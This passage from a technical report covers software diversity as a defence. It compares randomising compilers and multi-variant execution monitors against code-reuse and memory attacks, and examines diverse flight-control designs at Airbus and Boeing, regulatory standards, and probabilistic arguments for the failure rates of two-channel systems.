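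Some gadgets are much more likely to survive than others, so the surviving share fell more slowly than it would have if each extra variant had removed the same share of the remaining gadgets. In that case, the 26 per cent would have dropped below 2 per cent with four variants and to practically nothing with 16. Many of the surviving gadgets were near the start of the executable, where shuffling functions changes little. These differences in survival have the same effect as uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Common attacks need only about 10 to 20 different gadgets. If 3 per cent survive in a program with 5,000 gadgets, 150 remain, although they may not be the ones an attacker needs.

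Coffman and Gearhart also tested real exploits, using vulnerable programs from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They ran each of 123 exploits against 100 variants per technique. Some exploits took control of the program, and others read memory that should have been private.

| Technique | Control-taking exploits stopped | Memory-reading exploits stopped | Increase in run time |
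|---|---|---|---|
| Random instruction order | 1.6% | 0% | Slight |
| Shuffled functions | 5.6% | 0.8% | Slight |
| No-operation instructions | 8.5% | 4.7% | Slight |
| Substituted instructions | 16.9% | 5.1% | Slight |
| Added false branches | 57.9% | 12.1% | About 40% |
| Jumps routed through a table | 66.0% | 8.0% | About 360% |
| All six together | 72.6% | 13.2% | About 793% |

Randomizing the instruction order removed most shared gadgets but stopped almost no exploits, probably because few of these exploits needed gadgets. The exploits only had to demonstrate a vulnerability. A real attack has more stages and therefore more chances to fail, so Coffman and Gearhart think their figures understate the benefit. But a real attacker can also adapt an exploit that fails, whereas the exploits in this study were never changed.

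They also warn that a few variants may be easier to attack than the original, even if the average variant is harder. A unique copy also does little against attacks that do not depend on layout. According to *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024), the randomising compiler from Irvine is suited to defending against code reuse but does much less against timing attacks, which infer a secret from how long a program takes to run.

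### When the layout leaks

An attacker who can read a program's memory does not need to guess its layout. Crane, Homescu and colleagues explain in *The Continuing Arms Race* that early randomising defences depended on memory staying secret. This assumption is close to circular, because it holds only if the program has no memory errors that let outsiders read its data, and a program without memory errors would not need the defence. A leak, unlike a wrong guess, often leaves no trace. It is therefore worrying that all six techniques together stopped only 13 per cent of the memory-reading exploits, as the second-to-last column of the table above shows.

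After a leak, the attacker can tailor the attack to the affected copy. Its owner then loses most of the protection, although other users' copies still differ. In 2013, researchers showed that an attack could do this tailoring automatically while the program was running.

One response is to let the processor execute code but not read it. A program must still keep pointers to its own functions in readable data, so some code addresses remain exposed. Replacing those pointers with pointers to intermediate jumps hides the real addresses, but an attacker may still work out what each pointer does and misuse it. Crane and colleagues added checks on these pointers, and their complete defence slowed standard test programs by 9.7 per cent on average. They acknowledge that it complicates an initially fairly simple strategy.

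Changing the layout while the system runs can also make leaked information outdated. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that such changes often have to happen within seconds, that few people have the necessary expertise, and that a scheme designed for one system rarely suits another. It suggests AI agents could generate the variants and schedule the changes.

### Variants that no single input can compromise

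A set of variants under a monitor can do without secrets. Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, trace the original design to Cox and colleagues, who introduced N-variant systems in 2006. In a system with two variants, A and B, each input goes through these steps:

1. The system copies the input to both variants, so the attacker cannot send them different data.
2. Both variants process it. Whenever one asks the operating system to do something, such as send a reply, the monitor makes it wait.
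3. If the other variant makes an equivalent request, the monitor carries out the request once and gives both variants the result.
4. If the requests differ, or one variant crashes, the monitor stops both.

The variants must differ in a way that no attack of a certain class can get around. Suppose that A can use only memory addresses 0 to 127 and B only 128 to 255, and that the item at address 70 in A is at 198 in B. An attack that has to supply an absolute address can supply only one:

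| Address in the attacker's input | Variant A | Variant B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Uses the address and may be compromised | Crashes | The monitor stops both |
| 198 | Crashes | Uses the address and may be compromised | The monitor stops both |

Every address falls into one of these two cases, so even an attacker who knows both layouts completely has no address that works in both variants. In a real program, A's addresses might all begin with the bit 0 and B's with the bit 1.

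The general argument needs two properties. First, the variants must stay in equivalent states on normal inputs, so that they are still equivalent when an attack arrives. Second, for every attack in the class, any input that compromises one variant must cause a visible alarm in another, so that the monitor can detect the attack.

In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two variants share no hard inputs within this class of attack. This follows from how the variants were built, whereas nobody can justify assuming it for programs written by two teams. If the conditions hold, the probability that such an attack succeeds undetected is zero.

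Other differences protect against other attacks. If each variant requires its own tag before every instruction, an attacker's injected instructions can carry the right tag for only one variant. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues extended the argument to attacks that corrupt data. For example, A could store a user's number normally and B could store it with every bit inverted. If an attacker overwrites both copies with 0, the administrator's number on Unix, A reads 0 but B reads 255, assuming eight-bit numbers. No single stored value can mean the same user in both variants.

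Running variants on different kinds of processor seems to make them differ even more. Voulimeneas, Song and colleagues (2019) designed a system that does this on separate computers, which greatly reduces the code that an attacker can reuse on both. But this does not guarantee detection, because the same bytes can be valid machine code on two kinds of processor. A winning entry in a 1984 programming contest contained a series of bytes that ran on both the VAX and the PDP-11.

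### Conditions and exceptions

The guarantee for separate address ranges holds only under these conditions:

- The program's normal behaviour does not depend on the actual addresses of its data.
- The attacker has to supply a complete address. Someone who can overwrite only the last part of an existing address leaves the first bit intact, and the result may be valid in both variants.
- Neither variant can alter the other's memory or bypass the monitor.
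- The monitor and the operating system have no faults that the attacker can exploit.

Attacks that use only relative positions are outside the class. If the furnace program's shut-off temperature directly follows the array in both variants, an overlong write to the array replaces it in both, and the input contains no address. Reversing the order of the data in one variant would help, because the same write would then overwrite something else in that variant.

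Stopping the variants also lets an attacker interrupt the service. Someone who can't steal data from a web server may still be able to shut it down repeatedly. Earlier multi-variant systems terminate when the variants diverge, but Rösti, Volckaert and colleagues describe one designed to survive attacks and keep running.

### Keeping the variants in step

Monitors usually compare the variants' requests to the operating system because a compromised program needs such requests to do damage outside its own memory. One variant, the leader, performs the input and output. The others, the followers, receive copies of the results.

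Waiting for every variant at every request is slow, so many monitors let the leader continue after less sensitive requests and check the followers' requests when they arrive. A compromised leader then has a short time to act before the monitor detects it. Vinck and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since monitors still make all the variants wait before particularly sensitive requests, such as one to start another program.

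Choosing where to run the monitor involves a similar compromise. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is fast and well protected, but a bug in it endangers the whole computer. A monitor in a separate process is less dangerous but slower, because the computer has to switch between processes several times for each request. Some systems use a separate process for sensitive requests and a faster monitor inside each variant for the rest.

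Variants can also diverge without an attack. If each reads the clock itself, they will get different times, so the monitor gives the others the leader's reading. Some processor instructions read a time counter or produce a random number without involving the operating system, and the monitor has to intercept those separately.

Variants of a program with several threads, which are sequences of instructions running at the same time, are harder to synchronize. Suppose one thread writes "door open" to a log and another writes "alarm on". The order may differ between variants, so the monitor would receive different requests. Volckaert, De Sutter and colleagues (2016) solved this in *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* by making the threads in every variant take turns in the same order. Test programs with four worker threads took 1.32 times as long as normal.

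The diversity itself causes some false alarms. Schelfhout, Jacobs and colleagues give an example in *Diagnosing and Neutralizing Address-Sensitive Behavior in Multi-Variant Execution Systems*, where a program prints objects in order of their memory addresses. Variants that place the objects differently print them in different orders. The group found address-dependent behaviour in widely used libraries and in the LLVM compiler. Their tool can recognise some harmless differences, such as equivalent addresses in an output, but if the variants have taken different paths through the program, a developer usually has to find and change the source code. This is a serious obstacle to varying the data layout, which protects against attacks that corrupt data without redirecting the program.

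Variants can also be compared at points other than their requests to the operating system. Baran proposes comparing the sequence of instructions that each variant executes, because a disturbance may change a program's path without changing its requests. Qin and Gu apply multi-variant execution to AI models, running several variants of a model's calculations and comparing them at checkpoints.

### What the monitor and the extra variants cost

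The monitor itself can add little overhead. Schelfhout and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent on programs that make many requests. Running the program more than once adds more, since two variants need about twice the memory and processor time. In early tests with two variants of the Apache web server, replies took about 18 per cent longer when the server was lightly loaded. At full load, the server's output fell by nearly half because the processor had no spare capacity for the second variant.

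Vinck and colleagues write that multi-variant execution has had little or no real-world use, partly because of this overhead and partly because many such systems need the program's full source code. Their prototype, FortDivide, runs several variants only in the parts of a program most exposed to attack, such as those that process user input, and a single variant elsewhere. It must bring the other variants up to date whenever the program enters an exposed part, and if this happens often, the overhead can be greater than that of running all the variants throughout.

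### Why more diversity can make a set weaker

Multiplying probabilities can underestimate an attacker's chance of defeating several variants at once. If an attack succeeds against a randomly chosen variant with probability *P*, multiplying gives *P*ᴺ for *N* variants, so a chance of one in a hundred against one variant becomes one in ten thousand against two. Galois' *Automated Software Diversity*, which describes the US research company's work on multi-variant systems, explains that an attacker can instead design one input for the whole set.

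Suppose an attack must make each variant jump to a certain function, which is at address 5 in variant A and address 9 in variant B. Both variants take the destination from the third number in the input. The attacker can put 5 or 9 there but not both, so the attack always fails on one variant.

Suppose the developer also randomises the data layout, so that B takes its destination from the fourth number. An attacker who knows the layouts can put 5 in third place and 9 in fourth, so each variant receives the address it needs. Either form of diversity can be useful alone, but adding the second removes the guarantee the first provided.

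Other protective measures can cause similar trouble. One compiler option protects return addresses, which tell the program where to continue when a function finishes, by moving vulnerable data away from them. But this also removes a way to detect attacks. An overlong write from one function's data to another's would otherwise have to overwrite a return address on the way, which would expose the attack because no single value works in both variants. Random gaps between variables can also hide an attack, because a write that would otherwise have damaged something important in one variant may land harmlessly in a gap.

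A technique can protect less than its probabilities suggest. Suppose each variant scrambles its variables with secret random keys, so that an attacker who overwrites one cannot predict what the program will read back. This gives almost no protection to a program that grants administrator rights whenever a variable called `is_admin` is not zero. The attacker's value might become 77 in one variant and 203 in the other, and both would grant the rights. The monitor can detect this attack if it compares the numbers as well as the decisions based on them.

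Galois recommends planning how the variants differ. Two of them, the "twins", should have the same relative data layout but different code layouts, address ranges and data keys. The attacker then has to give the twins different values at the same place in the input. A third variant can store its data in reverse order, so that a write past the end of an array reaches different variables than it does in the twins.

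Combining techniques in unique copies can also add little protection. Together, the six techniques in Coffman and Gearhart's table stopped 72.6 per cent of the control-taking exploits, not much more than the best technique alone. If they had worked independently, they would have stopped about 90 per cent, so they must have stopped many of the same exploits.

### Flaws that remain in every variant

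Some attacks use a program exactly as written. In the function below, the programmer forgot to check whether the user has permission to delete the record.

```
void delete_record(int user, int record) {
    erase(record);
}
```

Like the wrong formula in `average`, this mistake remains in every correct variant. A unique copy gives no protection, because the attacker only needs to know how to make the request. A monitor would detect nothing unusual.

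Rewriting the function automatically is unlikely to help if the tool treats the existing behaviour as correct. *PatchyBFT* (2026) describes using language models to rewrite functions in replicated servers, checking that the machine code has changed, and then running the rewritten server alongside unchanged ones to look for faults. A rewrite that also left out the permission check could pass these tests.

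A separately written version might include the check. If it ran alongside two compiled variants, the compiled pair could guarantee detection of certain memory attacks, and the third program might reveal that the others lacked the check by refusing the request. It would refuse only if its programmers had thought of the check or found it in the specification. The monitor would also have to stop when the programs disagreed, because in a majority vote the two compiled variants would outvote the third program.

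## Aircraft and nuclear systems: which forms of diversity were chosen, and why

Builders of airliners and nuclear reactors have had to choose a form of diversity and justify it to a regulator. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces, so a mistake common to all the computers could leave the pilot without control. Airbus guards against this by running different software on two types of computer. Boeing planned to write the 777's flight control software in three languages, but instead compiled a single program for three different processors.

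### Airbus: two types of computer

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Elevators pitch the nose up or down, ailerons roll the aircraft, and spoilers reduce a wing's lift. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around a Motorola processor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around an Intel one. The two types also have different circuits and functional specifications. Any one of the five computers can keep the aircraft flying safely.

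Each computer has a command channel, which sends orders to the actuators, and a monitoring channel, which checks those orders. The channels have separate processors, memories and power supplies, and they run different software. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and a standby computer takes over. The A320 therefore has four software packages, although one would have been enough to provide the same functions.

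The command and monitoring channels run different software so that a single mistake should not drive a control surface the wrong way. The ELACs also run different software from the SECs, so that one mistake should not shut down every computer.

The second type of computer is also simpler. The ELACs run the elaborate control laws, which use measurements of the aircraft's motion and keep it within safe limits. The SECs have only direct laws, under which each surface moves in proportion to the stick. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris argue in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that having fewer functions makes the SECs more robust.

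Airbus kept this arrangement in later aircraft, where the two types are called primary and secondary computers. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, lists how the hardware and programming changed:

| Aircraft | Computer | Processor | Command channel | Monitoring channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330/A340 | Primary | Intel 80386 | Automatic coding, assembly language | Automatic coding, PL/M |
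| A330/A340 | Secondary | Intel 80286 | Hand coding, assembly language | Hand coding, Pascal |
| A380 | Primary | PowerPC 755 | Automatic coding | Hand coding |
| A380 | Secondary | Sharc | Automatic coding | Hand coding |

In automatic coding, engineers draw control functions as diagrams in a formal graphic language, and a tool turns the diagrams into a program. According to Briere and colleagues, the tool for the A340's primary computers had one translator for the command channel and another for the monitoring channel. This resembles diverse compiling, except that the translators work from diagrams instead of source code. A translator's mistake should affect only one channel, but a mistake in a diagram that both channels use would affect both.

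Keeping the hardware different has become harder because fewer companies now make electronic components, so two design teams that choose their parts separately may well pick some of the same ones. Traverse and colleagues report that Airbus therefore has the two teams agree to use different components. The same reasoning applied in Salako and Strigini's compiler example, where deliberately choosing different compilers protected better than choosing each one independently at random.

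### Boeing: one program, three compilers

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three computing lanes. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) lists the processors as an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050, one in each lane. The different processors required different Ada compilers.

According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), all three lanes in each computer calculate the same control laws, and one lane acts as master and transmits the results. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command for an actuator with those of the other two computers and sends out the middle value.

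Bartley also calls the nine lanes identical, despite the different processors listed. The lanes perform the same calculations and share a source program, but their hardware and machine code differ. That difference hardly matters in Bartley's passage, which is about surviving the loss of a component. In this report's terms, each computer runs three variants, and the three computers are copies of one another.

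Ashmore and colleagues also state that separate teams developed the software for each lane, but Hill (1997), in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, says that Boeing compiled common Ada source code for the three processors. Hill was the 777's chief engineer for embedded software, so this account is more reliable. In the online post *Re*, Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalls the same arrangement from conference material. The separate teams were probably part of the plan that Boeing abandoned.

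### Why Boeing dropped separate teams

According to Hill, Boeing originally planned to write the source code in three languages. It changed its mind after long study. The change raised its short-term costs, so the reason was not an immediate saving, although one program is presumably cheaper to maintain than three.

Ying Chin Yeh, a Boeing flight controls engineer, explained the engineering reasons in a 1998 conference paper, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*. Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum, reproduces the relevant passage. Yeh began with the university experiments, which had found similar errors in programs that teams had developed independently. In Boeing's own experience, errors came most often from basic requirements that were wrong or misinterpreted.

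Close contact between the engineers who write the requirements and the programmers who implement them reduces misinterpretation. Programmers can also point out the software's limitations while the engineers are still writing the requirements. Yeh argued that dissimilar software prevents this contact because the teams have to stay apart.

Boeing had already seen this conflict on the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls. Ashmore and colleagues, citing another article by Yeh, report that the separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The teams in NASA's navigation experiment had a similar difficulty and sent in about 150 questions each.

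Yeh's premise agrees with the experiments, in which specification faults were the main source of common faults. But separate teams can still help expose a poor specification. In PODS, the reactor protection teams often filled gaps in the specification differently, which revealed the gaps when the programs disagreed. Teams can also be kept apart from each other and still have contact with the requirements engineers. At UCLA, each team could send written questions to a coordinator.

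Written questions are a weaker remedy, though, because programmers ask only about what they find unclear, while a conversation can also reveal a misunderstanding that neither side had noticed. Yeh's passage cites Boeing's experience but gives no figures to show whether conversation prevents more failures than separate programs would catch. Boeing's choice was reasonable if most of its dangerous faults did come from the requirements, but it made the company more dependent on finding every coding mistake before the aircraft flew.

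### Which faults remain shared

The table compares how far one mistake can spread in each design.

| Mistake | Airbus | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement for the aircraft | Both types of computer, if both specifications repeat it | All nine lanes |
| Error in the source code | Every copy of one software package | All nine lanes |
| Miscompilation | One type of computer, and only one of its channels if they use different tools | One lane in each computer |
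| Fault in the processor's design | Both channels of one type of computer | One lane in each computer |

The 777 is well protected against compiler and processor faults. If the compiler for the Intel processor mistranslates part of the program, the Intel lane may give a wrong command in all three computers at once, but the other two lanes in each computer can outvote it. The tests of C compilers suggest that two unrelated compilers would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

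The Airbus design is weaker against a fault in a processor's design, because the two channels of a computer have essentially the same hardware. The channels would detect the fault only if their different software made it show up differently in each. If they detected it, control could pass to the other type of computer.

A source-code error in the 777's flight computers may put the same wrong command on all nine lanes, and comparing the lanes would not reveal it. The remaining protection lies outside these computers. In direct mode, the mainly analogue units that drive the actuators stop processing the flight computers' commands, and the surfaces follow the pilot's controls. Pilots can also adjust the horizontal stabiliser and move two spoilers mechanically.

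The A320 has a mechanical connection to the rudder and the stabiliser. On the A380 Airbus added an electrical backup with an analogue control module, and on the A350 that module is digital. Such a backup uses a different and much simpler method than the main computers, but it can help only after a person or an automatic check detects that those computers are wrong.

### What service experience shows

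Traverse and colleagues describe two flights on which the second type of computer proved useful. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs stopped as the temperature rose, because one batch contained a component that did not tolerate the full specified temperature range, and the SECs took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component disabled the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them.

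Both failures began in hardware. They are good evidence for using two types of computer, but they don't show that different software has ever prevented an accident. The manufacturer's engineers chose both examples, and they do not say how often the different types failed together or how often a disagreement shut down a healthy computer.

A comparison can itself cause a common failure, as happened in Taiwan on 14 June 2020. An A330 landing at Taipei lost all three primary computers as it touched down. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes depended on those computers and did not work. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. None of the 87 people on board were hurt.

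ASN, an online database of air accidents, gives the investigators' findings. At touchdown the control system switches from its flight law to its ground law. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals at that moment, and the command and monitoring channels of the first computer were unusually far out of step. Their rudder orders differed by more than the threshold, so the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also out of step, and both computers shut down.

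Two working channels can disagree like this when they read a moving pedal at slightly different moments. Briere and colleagues write that Airbus allows for such timing differences when it sets its thresholds, but in this case the allowance was too small.

Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, classes the incident as a Byzantine fault because the two channels read different values of the same input. The term fits only loosely, since this could happen without any component being broken. The three primary computers were copies, so the same conditions disabled each of them. The secondary computers ran different software, but the functions that only the primary computers provided were still lost.

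The software involved had already supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known case, according to Ashmore and colleagues. A common fault can therefore remain undiscovered through long service, and some common failures occur without anyone noticing. Ashmore and colleagues also describe a weapons test of a military aircraft type with dozens in operational use. Engineers recorded far more data than usual and found that all the aircraft's computers failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted until the computers restarted, and the pilot noticed nothing.

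### How much credit regulators give

Airliner rules in the United States and Europe require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers calculate such probabilities for physical failures. For design mistakes, they must show that they followed a strict development process. Traverse and colleagues point out that the rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate design mistakes, unless the manufacturer wants to reduce the effort spent on development assurance.

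Airbus does not use its different programs for that purpose. Briere and colleagues call dissimilarity an additional precaution and say that each program must still be as good as the company can make it.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, takes a similar position. Ashmore and colleagues summarise its two main reservations about dissimilar software. First, an error made before the versions diverge, such as one in their common requirements, can still end up in all of them. Second, the degree of dissimilarity, and so the protection it gives, is usually impossible to measure. An applicant can therefore offer dissimilar software as extra protection but not as a substitute for the standard's other activities.

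DO-178C accepts different compilers, different languages and separate teams as ways to make software dissimilar. By the standard's own reasoning, however, variants from two compilers still share everything up to and including the source code, so it gives no basis for treating the 777's three lanes as three independent programs.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires developers to analyse common causes of failure and take effective measures against any credible ones they find. Its list of techniques includes monitoring by different means, but the standard states that no algorithm for combining its techniques will be correct for every application. It gives diversity limited credit. The standard grades each element by how well its development guards against design mistakes. If a safety function fails only when two elements of the same grade are both faulty,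 and the developer can justify that they are sufficiently independent, the pair can count as one grade higher.

The US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, is more demanding on paper. One of its criteria sets the probability of a common-mode failure at one in a billion unless the buyer specifies another figure, to be verified by fault trees and hazard analysis. A fault tree can combine probabilities, but the probability that two programs share a fault has to be supplied as an input.

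Nuclear regulators address common software faults more directly. The National Research Council observed in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) that regulators in other industries generally had no equivalent policy. It warned against simple comparisons, because other industries tend to treat every component as potentially critical to safety, while nuclear regulators separate safety systems from the rest.

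The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1993 policy requires an applicant to assume that a common software fault disables the digital safety system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and to work out what would happen. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This can be simpler equipment that performs the same function, or a different function that also keeps the plant safe. Operators also need separate displays and manual controls for critical functions.

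In its 2023 decision on the staff paper SECY-22-0076, the Commission kept this route and added another. An applicant can now use a risk assessment to argue that measures other than a diverse system deal adequately with the common fault. This gives designers more freedom, but the argument again depends on a probability of common failure that is hard to estimate.

The Commission warned in a 2011 guide, quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, that versions developed from the same software requirements may not fail independently. In 2022 an international group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers acknowledged that engineers still choose methods for making programs diverse by judgement, with limited support from research.

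### Why testing cannot supply the number

If a system runs for *T* hours without a failure, a tester can be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 4.6/*T* per hour. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 1,260 years to accumulate that many hours, and any significant change to the software would weaken the evidence collected before it.

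Traverse and colleagues counted more than 40 million flight hours for the Airbus fly-by-wire family. Even if all those hours had used the same software without a catastrophic failure, they would show only that such failures occur less than about 1.2 times per ten million flight hours. The 777's requirement for its flight computers is stricter, at one per ten billion flight hours.

Testing each version separately does not avoid the problem, because multiplying the two failure rates would assume that the versions fail independently.

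Certifiers have long known about this gap. *Design for validation*, a conference paper on flight-critical systems, quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Perry conceded that the authority could not fully verify that the A320's software was error-free, and added, "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life."

### A second channel that may be perfect

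In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to argue for a very low joint failure rate without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their method applies to a system with a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it may have no faults. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand (an occasion when the system has to act).

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system uses computers, and the secondary system uses hard-wired magnetic logic.

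Let *p*_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and let *q*_B be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that some demand exists on which it would fail. A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect:

P(A fails and B fails) = P(A fails, B fails and B is imperfect).

To be cautious, suppose that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This can only increase the result, so

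P(A fails and B fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *q*_B.

The multiplication in the last step is valid, but multiplying two failure rates would not be, because the same demand can be difficult for two imperfect channels, making one more likely to fail when the other does. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If *p*_A is known, knowing that B has a fault does not help predict whether A will fail on the next demand.

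Suppose that *p*_A is one in 10,000 and *q*_B is one in 1,000. The system then fails on at most one demand in ten million. Showing by testing that A meets its one-in-10,000 figure, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure. Testing the whole system directly to one in ten million would take about 46 million. The evidence for *q*_B has to come from a source other than failure counts, such as a mathematical proof, exhaustive testing of a very small device, or a thorough design review.

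In practice an assessor does not know either number exactly, and one discovery could undermine both. If the engineers have misunderstood how the reactor behaves, A may fail more often than the tests suggested, and B may faithfully carry out the wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared mistake makes both channels useless. If the remaining doubts about A and B are unrelated, the bound becomes

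*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates of *p*_A and *q*_B if no such mistake exists. With *C* at one in 100,000 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 1.01 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from *C*, so improving either channel would hardly help. The assessor would have to reduce the chance of a shared mistake, for example by having B measure a different physical quantity and writing its requirements separately.

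The hardest number to justify is *q*_B. A proof may persuade an assessor that B is very probably correct, but it doesn't show whether the remaining doubt is one in 100 or one in 1,000. A proof about the source code also leaves out the compiler, so *q*_B has to include the chance of a miscompilation. Random hardware failures need a separate calculation, because hardware can break even when the design is perfect.

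If both channels were compiled from one source program, any fault in the source could make both fail, so *C* would have to cover all such faults, much like *s* in the earlier calculation for compiled variants. The simpler Airbus computers and the 777's analogue direct mode come closer to the two-channel idea. But a reactor protection system only has to shut the plant down, which either channel can do alone, while an aircraft's backup has to take control at the right moment. The incident at Taipei shows that a needless handover or shutdown can also be dangerous.

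### Estimating common failures by injecting faults

A developer who has two versions but has seen no joint failures can plant faults in both and count how often the versions fail together. Let *r*_ij be the fraction of inputs on which both fail when version A contains fault *i* and version B contains fault *j*. Let *π*_ij be the probability that the real versions contain this pair of faults. If each version has at most one fault, the probability of joint failure on a random input is

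Σ *π*_ij × *r*_ij,

added up over all pairs. Fault injection measures *r*_ij well, because planted faults can be chosen to cause failures often enough to count. It does not measure *π*_ij, which depends on the mistakes that real programmers make.

For example, suppose that injecting the same wrong pressure limit into two reactor protection programs makes them fail together on 2 inputs in 10,000. If an ambiguous document creates a 1 per cent chance that both teams make this mistake, the mistake adds two in a million to the probability of joint failure. If each team instead has an independent 1 per cent chance of making it, the mistake adds two in 100 million. The estimates differ a hundredfold, although the injected faults behave identically in both cases.

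The result depends largely on which faults are planted. In the follow-up to PODS, some pairs of known faults caused joint failures far more often than would be expected if the faults caused failures independently, and others far less often. The rather contrived experiment from which Littlewood and Miller obtained a negative covariance also used planted errors.

Fault injection is more dependable for finding places where supposedly different programs share a weakness. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Voas and colleagues in which faults injected into the initialisation of several programs caused common failures, even though the programs were otherwise quite diverse. A developer who finds such a weak point can redesign it without knowing how likely the fault was.

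For compiled variants, the method can use real compiler faults. A developer could build a program with old compiler releases that have known miscompilations, run each build beside a variant from another compiler, and count how many wrong outputs the comparison catches. However, these known faults may differ from those still undiscovered in the compilers the project uses.
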